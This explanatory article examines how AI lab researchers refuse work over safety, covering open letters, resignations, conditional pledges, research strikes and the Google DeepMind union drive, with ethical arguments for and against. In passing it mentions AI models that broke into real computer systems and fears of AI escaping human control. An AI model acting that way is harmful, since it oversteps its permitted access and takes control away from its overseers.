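# Collective Refusal of Work by AI Researchers over Safety: When It Is Justified and Whether It Works

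## Forms of refusal and who takes part

Collective refusal of work means that several workers agree to withhold some or all of their labour, or credibly threaten to do so. Employees mostly use it over pay and hours, but in artificial intelligence the grievance is often that the employer's technology is dangerous. Researchers who think so have signed open letters, resigned publicly and talked about striking. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control, while others object to how customers, especially governments and armies, may use them.

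Most of these researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are named most often; longer lists add Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A frontier lab sells access to its current model (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products) while it trains the next one, which requires very specialised people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that these people are so scarce that pay packages for the most sought-after reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. That scarcity is the main reason anyone thinks a refusal by a few hundred people could matter.

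### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes AI models more powerful, while safety research is meant to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, was a capability researcher at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. His task was to make models stronger and more autonomous, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. At first the job felt to him much like any other mathematical research. Four months after joining Anthropic he resigned, frightened by what he expected the next models to be able to do.

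The boundary between capability and safety research is not always clear. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, sketches how a lab might halt capability research and continue everything else. The halt would cover all frontier training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and perhaps small-scale capability experiments. Staff would move to product work or to alignment, the part of safety research that studies whether a model does what people want. Irving would let each company draw the line according to its existing teams, because a definition every lab could accept is much harder to reach.

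Whose refusal matters depends on where one draws the line between safety and capability research. If safety researchers stop work, developers still build the next model, but with less checking. Most proposals therefore ask people to stop capability research and continue safety research, much as hospital staff keep emergency wards open during a strike. But many of the public objectors are safety researchers, and a strike by them alone would not stop the capability research they fear.

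### From letters to resignations

The table lists the forms of refusal from the least to the most sacrifice by the worker, and pressure on the employer rises in roughly the same order. The conditional pledge comes last because the sacrifice it requires depends on what other people do.

| Form | What workers do | Work withheld | Cost to the worker | Pressure on the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
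| Open letter | Sign a public statement | None | Usually low | Bad publicity, and a hint of stronger action |
| Refusal of one project | Decline a particular contract or model | That project | Reassignment, discipline or dismissal | Delay while managers find other staff |
| Research strike | Stay employed but decline to improve a particular product or model | The improvements | Discipline, if managers notice | Slower progress against rivals |
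| Walkout | Stop work openly for a time | All of it, temporarily | Lost pay, possible dismissal | A visible stoppage |
| Mass resignation | Leave together | All of it, for good | Salary and shares not yet earned | Loss of people who are hard to replace |
| Conditional pledge | Promise to stop once enough others have promised | None until the condition is met | Low at first, then that of a walkout or worse | A public count of willing staff, then a stoppage |

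Signing an open letter is only speech, but it carries some risk. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied 1,134 signatures from the website of a July 2026 staff letter, and 267 of them were anonymous. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for what it called a breach of trust, and the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Curi reports that the company's stated reason was the mishandling of sensitive information, so it is hard to tell how much their criticism contributed to the firings.

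The mildest way to withhold work is to refuse a single project. Staff at DeepMind's London office who want Google to recognise a union to bargain for them are asking for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Such a right would spare the refuser's conscience but might not change the project, since a manager could pass the task to a colleague. This depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone or something else would do the work a refuser leaves undone. A dozen engineers who share a rare skill and refuse together are much harder to replace than one.

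In a research strike, people come to work but do only part of their jobs. DeepMind staff were considering a version in which they would hold back work likely to improve Gemini significantly, "while avoiding detection" by making smaller updates, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Secrecy would protect the strikers' jobs, but it would also remove much of their pressure on managers, who cannot concede anything to end a strike they do not know about and may blame slow progress on poor planning.

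A walkout is public, and it can disrupt the running product as well as its successor. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer who took part in the union drive, argued in an interview with Steinhorn (2026), *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that the companies could not withstand strikes because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. Her argument applies better to a walkout by maintenance engineers than to a research strike, which would leave the existing model running and delay only the improvements. Stopping maintenance would also affect everyone who relies on the product, a moral problem that delaying the next model mostly avoids.

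Mass resignation is the form of refusal in which both the employer and the workers lose the most. Resignations at frontier labs have so far looked more like clusters than mass resignations. At least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within one week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who posted a two-page letter. The four left three companies for different reasons, without the agreement that would have made their refusal collective.

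A conditional pledge is meant to secure that agreement in advance. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one in which each signer promises to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months, provided that at least N employees of every frontier lab in the world also sign. The paper leaves both numbers open and proposes first surveying lab employees to find out whether any wording is acceptable to them. "Walking away" could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety research.

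Suppose a pledge to stop work takes effect only once 50 staff at each of seven labs have signed. If six labs reach 50 and the seventh stops at 49, no signer has to stop work. This removes the fear of stopping alone while rivals carry on, but it also means that too few signatures at one lab can block the whole stoppage. That is a serious weakness because staff at the Chinese labs may face heavier penalties for organising. Until every lab reaches the threshold, signers have only made a statement, although their promise to make a personal sacrifice tells the public more about their fears than signing an ordinary letter would.

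### Whether anyone has held a research strike

Letters, resignations and threats are common, but no research strike appears to have taken place at a frontier lab by early December 2026. In May Nolan reported that the Communication Workers Union counted research strikes as part of its campaign against Google's military contracts, but described them as something staff would do, and *The Guardian* reported that staff were still considering them. On 1 December Steinhorn quoted Liguori as saying, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

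Some doubt remains, because people who strike in secret leave little trace. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, during an open dispute with staff over defence contracts. Three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) attributed the delays to the company's failure to prioritise AI coding abilities, though the timing might suggest a link to the strike plan.

Security officers, not researchers, held a strike vote that did make the news. *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 14,000 officers, who guard the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, authorised a strike in September 2026. They work for staffing agencies and were complaining of unfair labour practices.

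### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see their organisation getting worse can choose exit, which means leaving, for example by resigning quietly. They can also choose voice, which means staying and trying to repair the organisation through complaints and proposals, for example by signing a letter.

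Strikers withdraw their labour, as people who resign do, but they keep their jobs and can offer to return if management meets their demand. Someone who has resigned has no work left to offer in exchange for a concession. The advantage of resigning is that the person no longer helps to build the technology, whatever the company decides.

Exit and voice also reinforce each other. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to retain their best researchers, which suggests that executives listen to researchers because they could leave. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised it in public, two current employees confirmed some of what he had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science. But people who leave are not always free to speak. Liguori published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers,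 which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend it.

### Two kinds of safety objection

Coxon and Liguori both left over safety but meant different things by it. Researchers still give AI systems their ideas and direction, but Coxon feared that humans might begin to lose control of the research process itself. Liguori was concerned about misuse, because she thought DeepMind's military contracts lacked proper human oversight of the automated "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, distinguished her reasons from "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

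Safety research that made models obey their users perfectly would address much of Coxon's worry but not Liguori's, because an army could still use an obedient model to kill and a government could use one to spy. According to Lovely, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a letter in early 2026 opposing such misuse, specifically domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

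Staff also want different things from their employer depending on their objection. Those who object to misuse can name a red line, a stated act by the employer that would trigger refusal, such as signing a particular contract. The company can agree to their demand and still build models. Staff who fear loss of control want the company to slow or stop its core work. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign with the Pentagon, but does not expect them to stop their employers from racing to build ever more capable AI. That seems right as a default, although it is a guess, since nobody has yet applied this kind of pressure in full.

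The main objection may vary by country. One current DeepMind employee in London told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI threatening human existence than about contracts with war departments. This is one person's impression, and the letter against surveillance and autonomous killing shows that many staff at American companies care about misuse too.

### Three positions and what divides them

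One camp holds that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues for this position. A second camp, which includes the DeepMind union organisers, wants researchers to keep their jobs and bargain together for a say over what they build and who uses it. A third wants researchers to keep working at the more careful labs, so that those labs reach powerful AI first and can use their lead to make it safe.

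The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of the third position in autumn 2026, in a post against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In the dispute that followed, Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) uses the label for an employee who quits and warns the world, while Irving uses it for a company that pauses its own research. An argument against a company's pause therefore need not count against an employee's resignation. Mowshowitz notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

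Behind the three positions lie five questions, on which a person can take different sides:

- Is refusal permissible, or even a duty? Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to help build a possibly lethal technology has an answer before any talk of consequences. Someone who thinks the careful labs are the best protection available may see leaving as a kind of desertion.
- Would it harm the public? A stoppage could interrupt services that people rely on, hold back useful discoveries, or thin out the staff who check models for danger.
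- Would it change the pace of AI? This turns on replaceability: whether rival labs, new recruits or AI systems themselves would soon do the missing work.
- Would it change decisions? A refusal that delays nothing might still move a company to drop a contract or a government to regulate, and one that causes a real delay might move nobody.
- What would it cost the worker? Dismissal, lost shares and, for foreign staff, a lost visa weigh on anyone deciding whether to join, and so on whether enough people ever will.

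## The case for refusing the work

People have long turned down jobs at weapons factories and tobacco companies because they did not want to earn a living by endangering others. The case for refusing to work at a frontier lab extends that reasoning to AI, in five steps:

1. Capability research at a frontier lab adds to a serious risk of grave harm, and most of the people in danger never agreed to it.
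2. Anyone who knowingly adds to such a risk shares responsibility for it, however small the addition.
3. A contract of employment does not cancel that responsibility.
4. A researcher who sees this must therefore stop doing the work.
5. Researchers who stop together reduce the risk more than researchers who stop one at a time, so they should stop together.

Consent matters because an AI system that escaped human control would endanger people who, unlike a test pilot, never chose the risk and may never have heard of the company that built it. When Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he made this complaint in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He called the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (workplace chat software).

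A lack of consent is not enough to make work wrong, though. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians, and few people think this immoral, because the risk is small, pedestrians benefit from roads too, and elected legislatures set the rules. Anyone who condemns AI work has to show that its risk is much larger or that nobody accountable to the public has set rules for it, and Coxon believed both.

### Small shares of a large harm

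Hundreds of people or more work on a frontier model, so any one researcher can say that her own share makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press raises the current on a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but together the presses leave every victim in severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. It is wrong when the person knows the combined effect and believes that enough others will act the same way.

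That last condition bears on an excuse Coxon quoted in his post, that "it's happening anyway". For Parfit, knowing that the other torturers will press their buttons is part of what makes it wrong to press one's own. But in his example, nobody is waiting to replace a torturer who walks out. If researchers at AI labs are easy to replace, his argument is harder to apply to them.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally play their part in it, even if their own part doesn't change the outcome. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many bombers took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, but in his view every airman was still accountable for the fire. By the same reasoning, a researcher cannot excuse her part in a project on the grounds that another applicant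 would have taken her job.

Kutz's principle fits most easily where harm is the purpose of the work. The Dresden crews meant to burn the city, and an engineer who tunes software to pick targets for an army also intends harm. AI researchers mean to build something useful, and losing control of AI would be an accident. A closer comparison is with the staff of a chemical plant who keep it running despite a fault they know about. They do not intend a leak, but they share the blame if one happens because they knowingly ran a risk they could not justify. The charge against AI researchers is then recklessness, and it depends on how large the risk is and whether anything justifies running it.

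Advocates of refusal on AI safety forums compare the work to pushing a bus full of children, including the pushers' own, towards a precipice while being paid for every step. They argue that it would be absurd to keep pushing for fear that others will collect the money, since those others would lose their children too. If the fall is certain, stopping is plain self-interest, as the analogy suggests. One forum reply argued that if the odds are about ten per cent and the researcher is easily replaced, stopping is a sacrifice for other people. Such a sacrifice deserves praise but is harder to demand.

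### What the professional codes require

Engineers and computer scientists have codes of ethics that rank the public above the employer, which supports the claim that people remain responsible for what they do in their jobs. Members of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical engineers, commit to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States uses almost the same words. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, requires members to make the public good their "central concern".

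The IEEE and ACM codes of ethics mostly require members to warn of danger, and offer much less guidance on refusing work. IEEE members must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. ACM members must report signs of risk, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" under the code to blow the whistle. The ACM code also has a rule that fits frontier models well: developers must keep reassessing a system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict, "or it should not be deployed". Even this rule restricts only a model's release and lets people continue the research behind it.

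Only the NSPE code requires anyone to stop work, and only in a narrow case. If an employer insists on plans that do not meet the applicable engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. An AI researcher could hardly invoke this clause, because nobody has settled standards for training a frontier model comparable to those for designing a bridge. The NSPE also has no tradition of collective refusal, and late twentieth-century editions of its code forbade engineers to join "strikes, picket lines, or other collective coercive action".

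### The people who left in 2026

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to change Google's policies before he resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, he says his campaign began over Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. It widened in February, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner feared that Google would accept terms without such limits, and about 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist. Turner also took holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate them, but Turner never received their assessment. Google signed a classified deal in late April, just after more than 600 employees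 had sent a letter asking it to refuse such work. Turner says nothing in the deal about weapons or surveillance binds the Pentagon.

Turner's hardest question is for colleagues who signed a 2018 public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself all signed it. Turner asks how a signer can stay at a company that has given up its right to forbid the use of its model in such weapons. A signer might reply that failing to prohibit something is different from supporting it. Turner answers that people who agreed not to know what the army does with the model can't use their ignorance as a defence. He thinks an honest signer would explain in public how staying fits the pledge, admit to having given the pledge up, or quit.

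This argument is narrower than the general case for refusal but harder to reject, because the signers chose the red line themselves and the argument doesn't require estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Its weak point is the word "support", which could cover anything from building a weapon to improving a model that an army may also use. Google also had not abandoned every limit. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

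On 5 August Turner added a note that Dean had left Google. He praised Dean for honouring the pledge but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon deal. In March, Dean had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic while Google stayed silent. Without a stated reason, his departure is weak evidence that the pledge led him to leave.

Turner also rejects the idea that people with ethical concerns should stay to steer the company. He points out that such people were present throughout the negotiations, yet the objecting employees won no binding concession. He adds that when people promise to refuse and then stay, everyone they bargain with learns to ignore their next promise.

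Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, objected to more than military contracts. Biddle reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to doubt her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply the Israeli military with cloud and AI services. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She also thought it a terrible idea to race to deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in society as it is now. A better contract might have kept Turner at Google for a while longer, but it is hard to see what Google could have offered Liguori.

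Her work on power grids also raises the question of how far complicity extends. Making a grid more efficient is weakly connected to a missile strike, but an engineer who improves Gemini is much more closely connected to one, because the company can sell the same model to a hospital and to an army.

Coxon decided to leave Anthropic after talking to its head of research about the plan for the coming year, according to 不懂经. He had assumed that society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached, but he found that some of the people involved no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. He accused both his former employers of irresponsibility, but told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to skip steps. His case against Anthropic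 is therefore largely a forecast, but he gave up money to act on it, leaving two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI.

Coxon asked whether other researchers should put their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he did not tell them to resign. He thought that agreements between American labs to slow down had become more realistic. Forlini (2026) objected that he had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. That is a fair criticism of what he offered the general public, but his request to colleagues was clearer, and it is as consistent with staying to bargain as with leaving.

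New York Magazine published its eight interviews on 5 October. The most useful idea in 不懂经's account of them is the "moral debt" described by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Lab leaders say that they must first gain power and will later use it for good, for instance to win sound regulation. But they gain it by building the technology they call dangerous, and they can put off repaying the debt for as long as any rival is still advancing. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, heard a different justification at each. OpenAI stressed the benefits and played down the extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and its competitors' irresponsibility. Both concluded that they should build more powerful models.

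Not all eight of these interviews support refusal. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, worried mostly about a painful transition for workers. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and founded an independent organisation to audit AI companies because he did not want them auditing themselves. Interviews with people who left also cannot show how many colleagues weighed the same reasons and stayed. Sharma wrote in his resignation letter of how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving Anthropic.

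A resignation from OpenAI's safety team complicates the usual advice to stop capability research and continue safety research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led the team's work on transparency, wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. According to 不懂经, Robinson had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model releases and found that he and his colleagues were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider fundamental change. If a company cannot launch a model without a safety report, the person who writes the report helps to launch it. Safety researchers can therefore be complicit too, unless they can hold back a release.

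### How probable the harm must be

People inside the labs give high estimates of the risk from AI. Hubinger, the alignment lead who backed Coxon's account, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than ten per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a five per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and ten per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were more worried.

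These numbers are judgements that nobody can check against past cases, but the argument for refusal would survive even if they were far too high. Hubinger's estimate of ten per cent over a decade is about one per cent a year. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody. If Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the yearly risk of human extinction would still be about as large as the risk of core damage that regulators tolerate at a single reactor.

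Some experts doubt that the evidence supports such fears. The security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) argue that the incidents on record, in which AI models broke into real computer systems, justify tighter oversight but not panic. The break-ins show that developers cannot fully control their models, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. A researcher who agrees with the specialists and expects AI to bring new medicines could reasonably keep working.

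The ten per cent figure is an estimate for AI as a whole, but a researcher deciding whether to quit needs to know how much her own work adds to the danger. Suppose it raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that equals eight expected deaths, and few people would take a job on those terms. But a colleague who thinks her own caution lowers the chance by the same amount can claim eight expected lives saved. Nobody can measure effects this small, so both may be guessing whether their work does good or harm.

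This explains how someone can believe the worst about AI and stay at a lab. One forum commenter put the odds of AI killing everyone above fifty per cent and still advised worried researchers to keep their jobs. The commenter argued that a replacement would be almost as capable and would care less, and that worried staff would need to be at the lab when many of them were ready to demand a pause. Hubinger's position is even easier to defend because his job is to make models safer.

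If the estimated risk of disaster is several per cent, a large salary or an interesting problem cannot justify adding to it. A researcher needs a specific reason to think that her work makes disaster less likely. It is not enough that her employer is more careful than its rivals, and many capability researchers would struggle to give a fuller reason.

People who object to misuse can rely less on calculations of risk. The Pentagon contract exists, and armed forces will quite likely use general-purpose models to plan attacks. Far fewer lives are at stake than in human extinction, and the disagreement is mostly about whether it is morally wrong to give a democratic state such tools without binding limits.

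### From stopping to organising others

A duty to stop contributing does not obviously include a duty to organise. Someone who resigns quietly no longer adds to the harm. Organising means persuading colleagues to risk their careers, which takes time, skill and courage. Most people also think duties to prevent others from causing harm are weaker than duties to avoid causing it. The fifth step of the argument therefore needs separate support.

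In a 1970 article, the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another. None of them could safely stop the attacker alone, but several could do it together. Held argued that when the right action is obvious, the strangers are responsible for failing to take it, and that when it is not obvious, they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide. AI researchers are much better placed to form such a group, since they know each other and already argue about these risks at work. But they disagree about what to do, so Held's reasoning more clearly supports a duty to confer and decide than a duty to strike.

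Some people owe more than this. Those who signed a pledge promised to act, and those who spent years making models more powerful have some reason to help repair what they now regret. Turner accepts that not everyone has to speak out on every issue. He criticizes people who had built a reputation on opposing autonomous weapons and then did little when a contract was under discussion.

Acting together also may not always do more than acting alone. Coxon had organised nobody, but his post reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with about one million for Sharma's resignation (Fortune, 2026). Turner expected that neither a strike nor even the departure of a hundred ordinary engineers would change Google's position, so he looked for a few people the company could not easily replace. The Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) gives some support to that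 plan, describing a small group of elite researchers whose approval any deal with Washington may need. Turner also saw that such a group could fail if managers offered large bonuses to a few members, because the rest would no longer be sure of each other and would stay too. After Google signed, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

Organisers also need a demand that the employer can meet. A forum proposal called for AI researchers to strike by refusing capability research until safety had caught up. One critic pointed out that a company can end a pay strike by raising pay, but could not end this one for years, so the strikers were in effect asking to change jobs or leave. Managers could grant a demand to move some staff to safety research within a month.

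## The case for staying and bargaining together

Those who want worried researchers to stay and organise start from the fact that even a demand managers could grant within a month needs employees to make it and to check that the company keeps its word. A researcher who resigns can hurt her employer only once. Managers then replace her or do without her, and they no longer have to consider what she would accept. Colleagues who stay and act together can threaten to withdraw their work over a military contract this spring and again over a rushed release next autumn. If managers give way each time, the group never has to carry out the threat.

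Suppose 100 researchers at a lab object strongly to how it behaves, and ten of them resign after each bad decision. After five such decisions, half have gone, but managers have never faced more than ten departures at once. If the 100 had organised instead, managers would have risked losing all of them each time. Resignations also change who is left. One participant in the online discussion *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that when worried staff move to a more careful company, fewer people at other companies feel strongly about safety, so a union there is less likely to improve it.

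A resignation can still help the people who stay. Employees who remain at DeepMind told Steinhorn that the bad publicity after Liguori left may have made managers more cautious in dealing with the union. Any such benefit depended on some employees staying.

Staff at a frontier lab have made one very large threat of this kind, though not to slow AI down. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and the staff kept their jobs. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, an advantage that people striking over safety would probably lack.

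Staff can keep using a threat only while managers believe it. If a union calls a strike and only forty people out of a thousand join, managers learn that they have little to fear, and the organisers may have less influence than before. A failed strike can therefore leave staff with as little leverage as if they had resigned.

### Scarcity and legal protection

In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026), Scott Alexander, who had argued against stopping unilaterally, argued for organising. The two positions are compatible because union members can keep working at the lab they think is most careful while pressing it to do better. Alexander claims that the scarcity of AI talent matters more than legal protection.

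There is a good argument that being hard to replace protects researchers better than the law does. A law against dismissing strikers usually gets a dismissed worker compensation, or the job back, only after months of argument. A company that cannot replace its researchers has a reason not to dismiss them at all, whatever the law allows. On this view, it matters little that no frontier lab recognises a group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff as a union. The group's influence would depend on how many hard-to-replace people would stop work if it asked them to.

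The American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 shows the risk of relying on scarce skills alone. Controllers took years to train, but federal law barred them from striking, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them two days after they walked out. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept a reduced service going. The strikers were as hard to replace as they had thought, and the government needed years to rebuild the workforce, but they had misjudged how much disruption it would accept. A frontier lab might accept less because its customers can switch to a rival, whereas airlines had no other air traffic service.

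Accounts differ on how scarce AI staff are. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's human resources team worries so much about people leaving that the company has had no layoffs in years. The technology also changes so fast that a new employee may finish training on a model just as another replaces it. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tech workers in general, and blames AI in particular. These accounts mostly describe different people. Ordinary software engineers have lost leverage, while researchers who know how to train a frontier model still have a great deal.

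That researcher's leverage may not last either. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over the work of improving models. Lovely expects companies to replace their most expensive staff with computer chips once AI can do AI research on its own. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they were organising now for the same reason.

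The argument for staying is weaker if staff will have leverage only for a short time, because the advantage of staying over resigning is that they can use their leverage repeatedly. That also gives them a reason to bargain early for things that last, such as seats on an oversight body. An individual right to refuse projects would be worth very little once software can do the refuser's job.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

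Staff at DeepMind's London office have taken this approach further than anyone else at a frontier lab. Their grievance goes back to Google's purchase of the company in 2014. Lovely writes that DeepMind's founders turned down about twice as much money from Facebook, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one, and to a clause that kept DeepMind's technology away from armed forces. The board met only once, in 2015.

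After a staff revolt in 2018, Google also publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Its parent company, Alphabet, dropped that promise in February 2025, and the union drive began the same month, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. The figure is easy to misread. Only people who had already joined the union took part, so it is poor evidence of what their colleagues think, and Google replied that staff as a whole had not voted on anything. The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to managers asking to represent around 1,000 people. The campaign had four main demands:

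- Google should stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI.
- It should restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

None of these demands is about pay. Google would lose contracts and goodwill in Washington if it ended military use, and the ethics body would revive something the company agreed to twelve years earlier.

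If Google refused, the organisers were considering protests and research strikes. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had worked by making a controversial project more trouble than the company thought it was worth. A research strike would add to that trouble by slowing work on Gemini. Google earns far more from Gemini than from any one military contract, so even a small delay could matter to it.

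In their letter, the unions gave managers ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediation. DeepMind declined recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days under British rules, which the parties could extend, and so delayed any attempt to force recognition by law.

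The talks went badly. WIRED reported in July that the first meeting included union officers, DeepMind employees, a mediator and human resources staff from DeepMind, but none of the company's leaders. The union side felt it had wasted its time. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, later called the company's approach an "administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith throughout and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

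Part of the trouble is that the two sides were discussing different things. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the request DeepMind had refused as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Human resources staff were an obvious choice for a meeting on those subjects, but they could not have conceded anything about the Pentagon. The company still holds that staff may bargain over such terms of employment but not over which contracts it signs. If it is right about the law, staff could win recognition without Google having to discuss their main demands.

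A recognised union would still give DeepMind staff regular meetings with managers, a way to find out how many colleagues agree with them, and experienced officers to run a dispute. Managers can also choose to discuss subjects that the law does not require them to discuss, and they are more likely to do so if they fear losing people. Alexander's point about scarcity matters most here, because the law may help staff least on the issues they care about.

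On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over union recognition in Britain, to confirm that they have enough support for a staff ballot, whose result would bind the company. The organisers wrote to all UK staff that day, "We want a say in how AI is developed and deployed." The organisers hope that British employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will use the same method.

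Ten days earlier, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access. A union with access can look for members, but the company does not have to bargain with it.

The committee may also have to decide who belongs to the bargaining unit, the staff for whom a union negotiates. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who belong to the same branch of the CWU, had such a dispute in October. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the committee planned a hearing on 29 October solely to settle who was in the unit, and expected to decide by 20 November. The DeepMind application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts the London office at 1,200. The difference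 could matter a great deal if some of the researchers who are hardest to replace don't count as product staff.

By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon, but no report gives a date. Recognition requires more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half of the 1,200 will take part. If 601 people voted, 301 votes, about a quarter of the office, could win recognition. That would be a weak basis for a strike, since the other three-quarters might keep working.

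The two employees who spoke to Steinhorn did so anonymously and said they had drawn on a Serbian student movement that had no public leaders. When a campaign has no public leader, managers have nobody obvious to dismiss or promote. But undecided colleagues may find it harder to trust a campaign whose organisers they cannot name.

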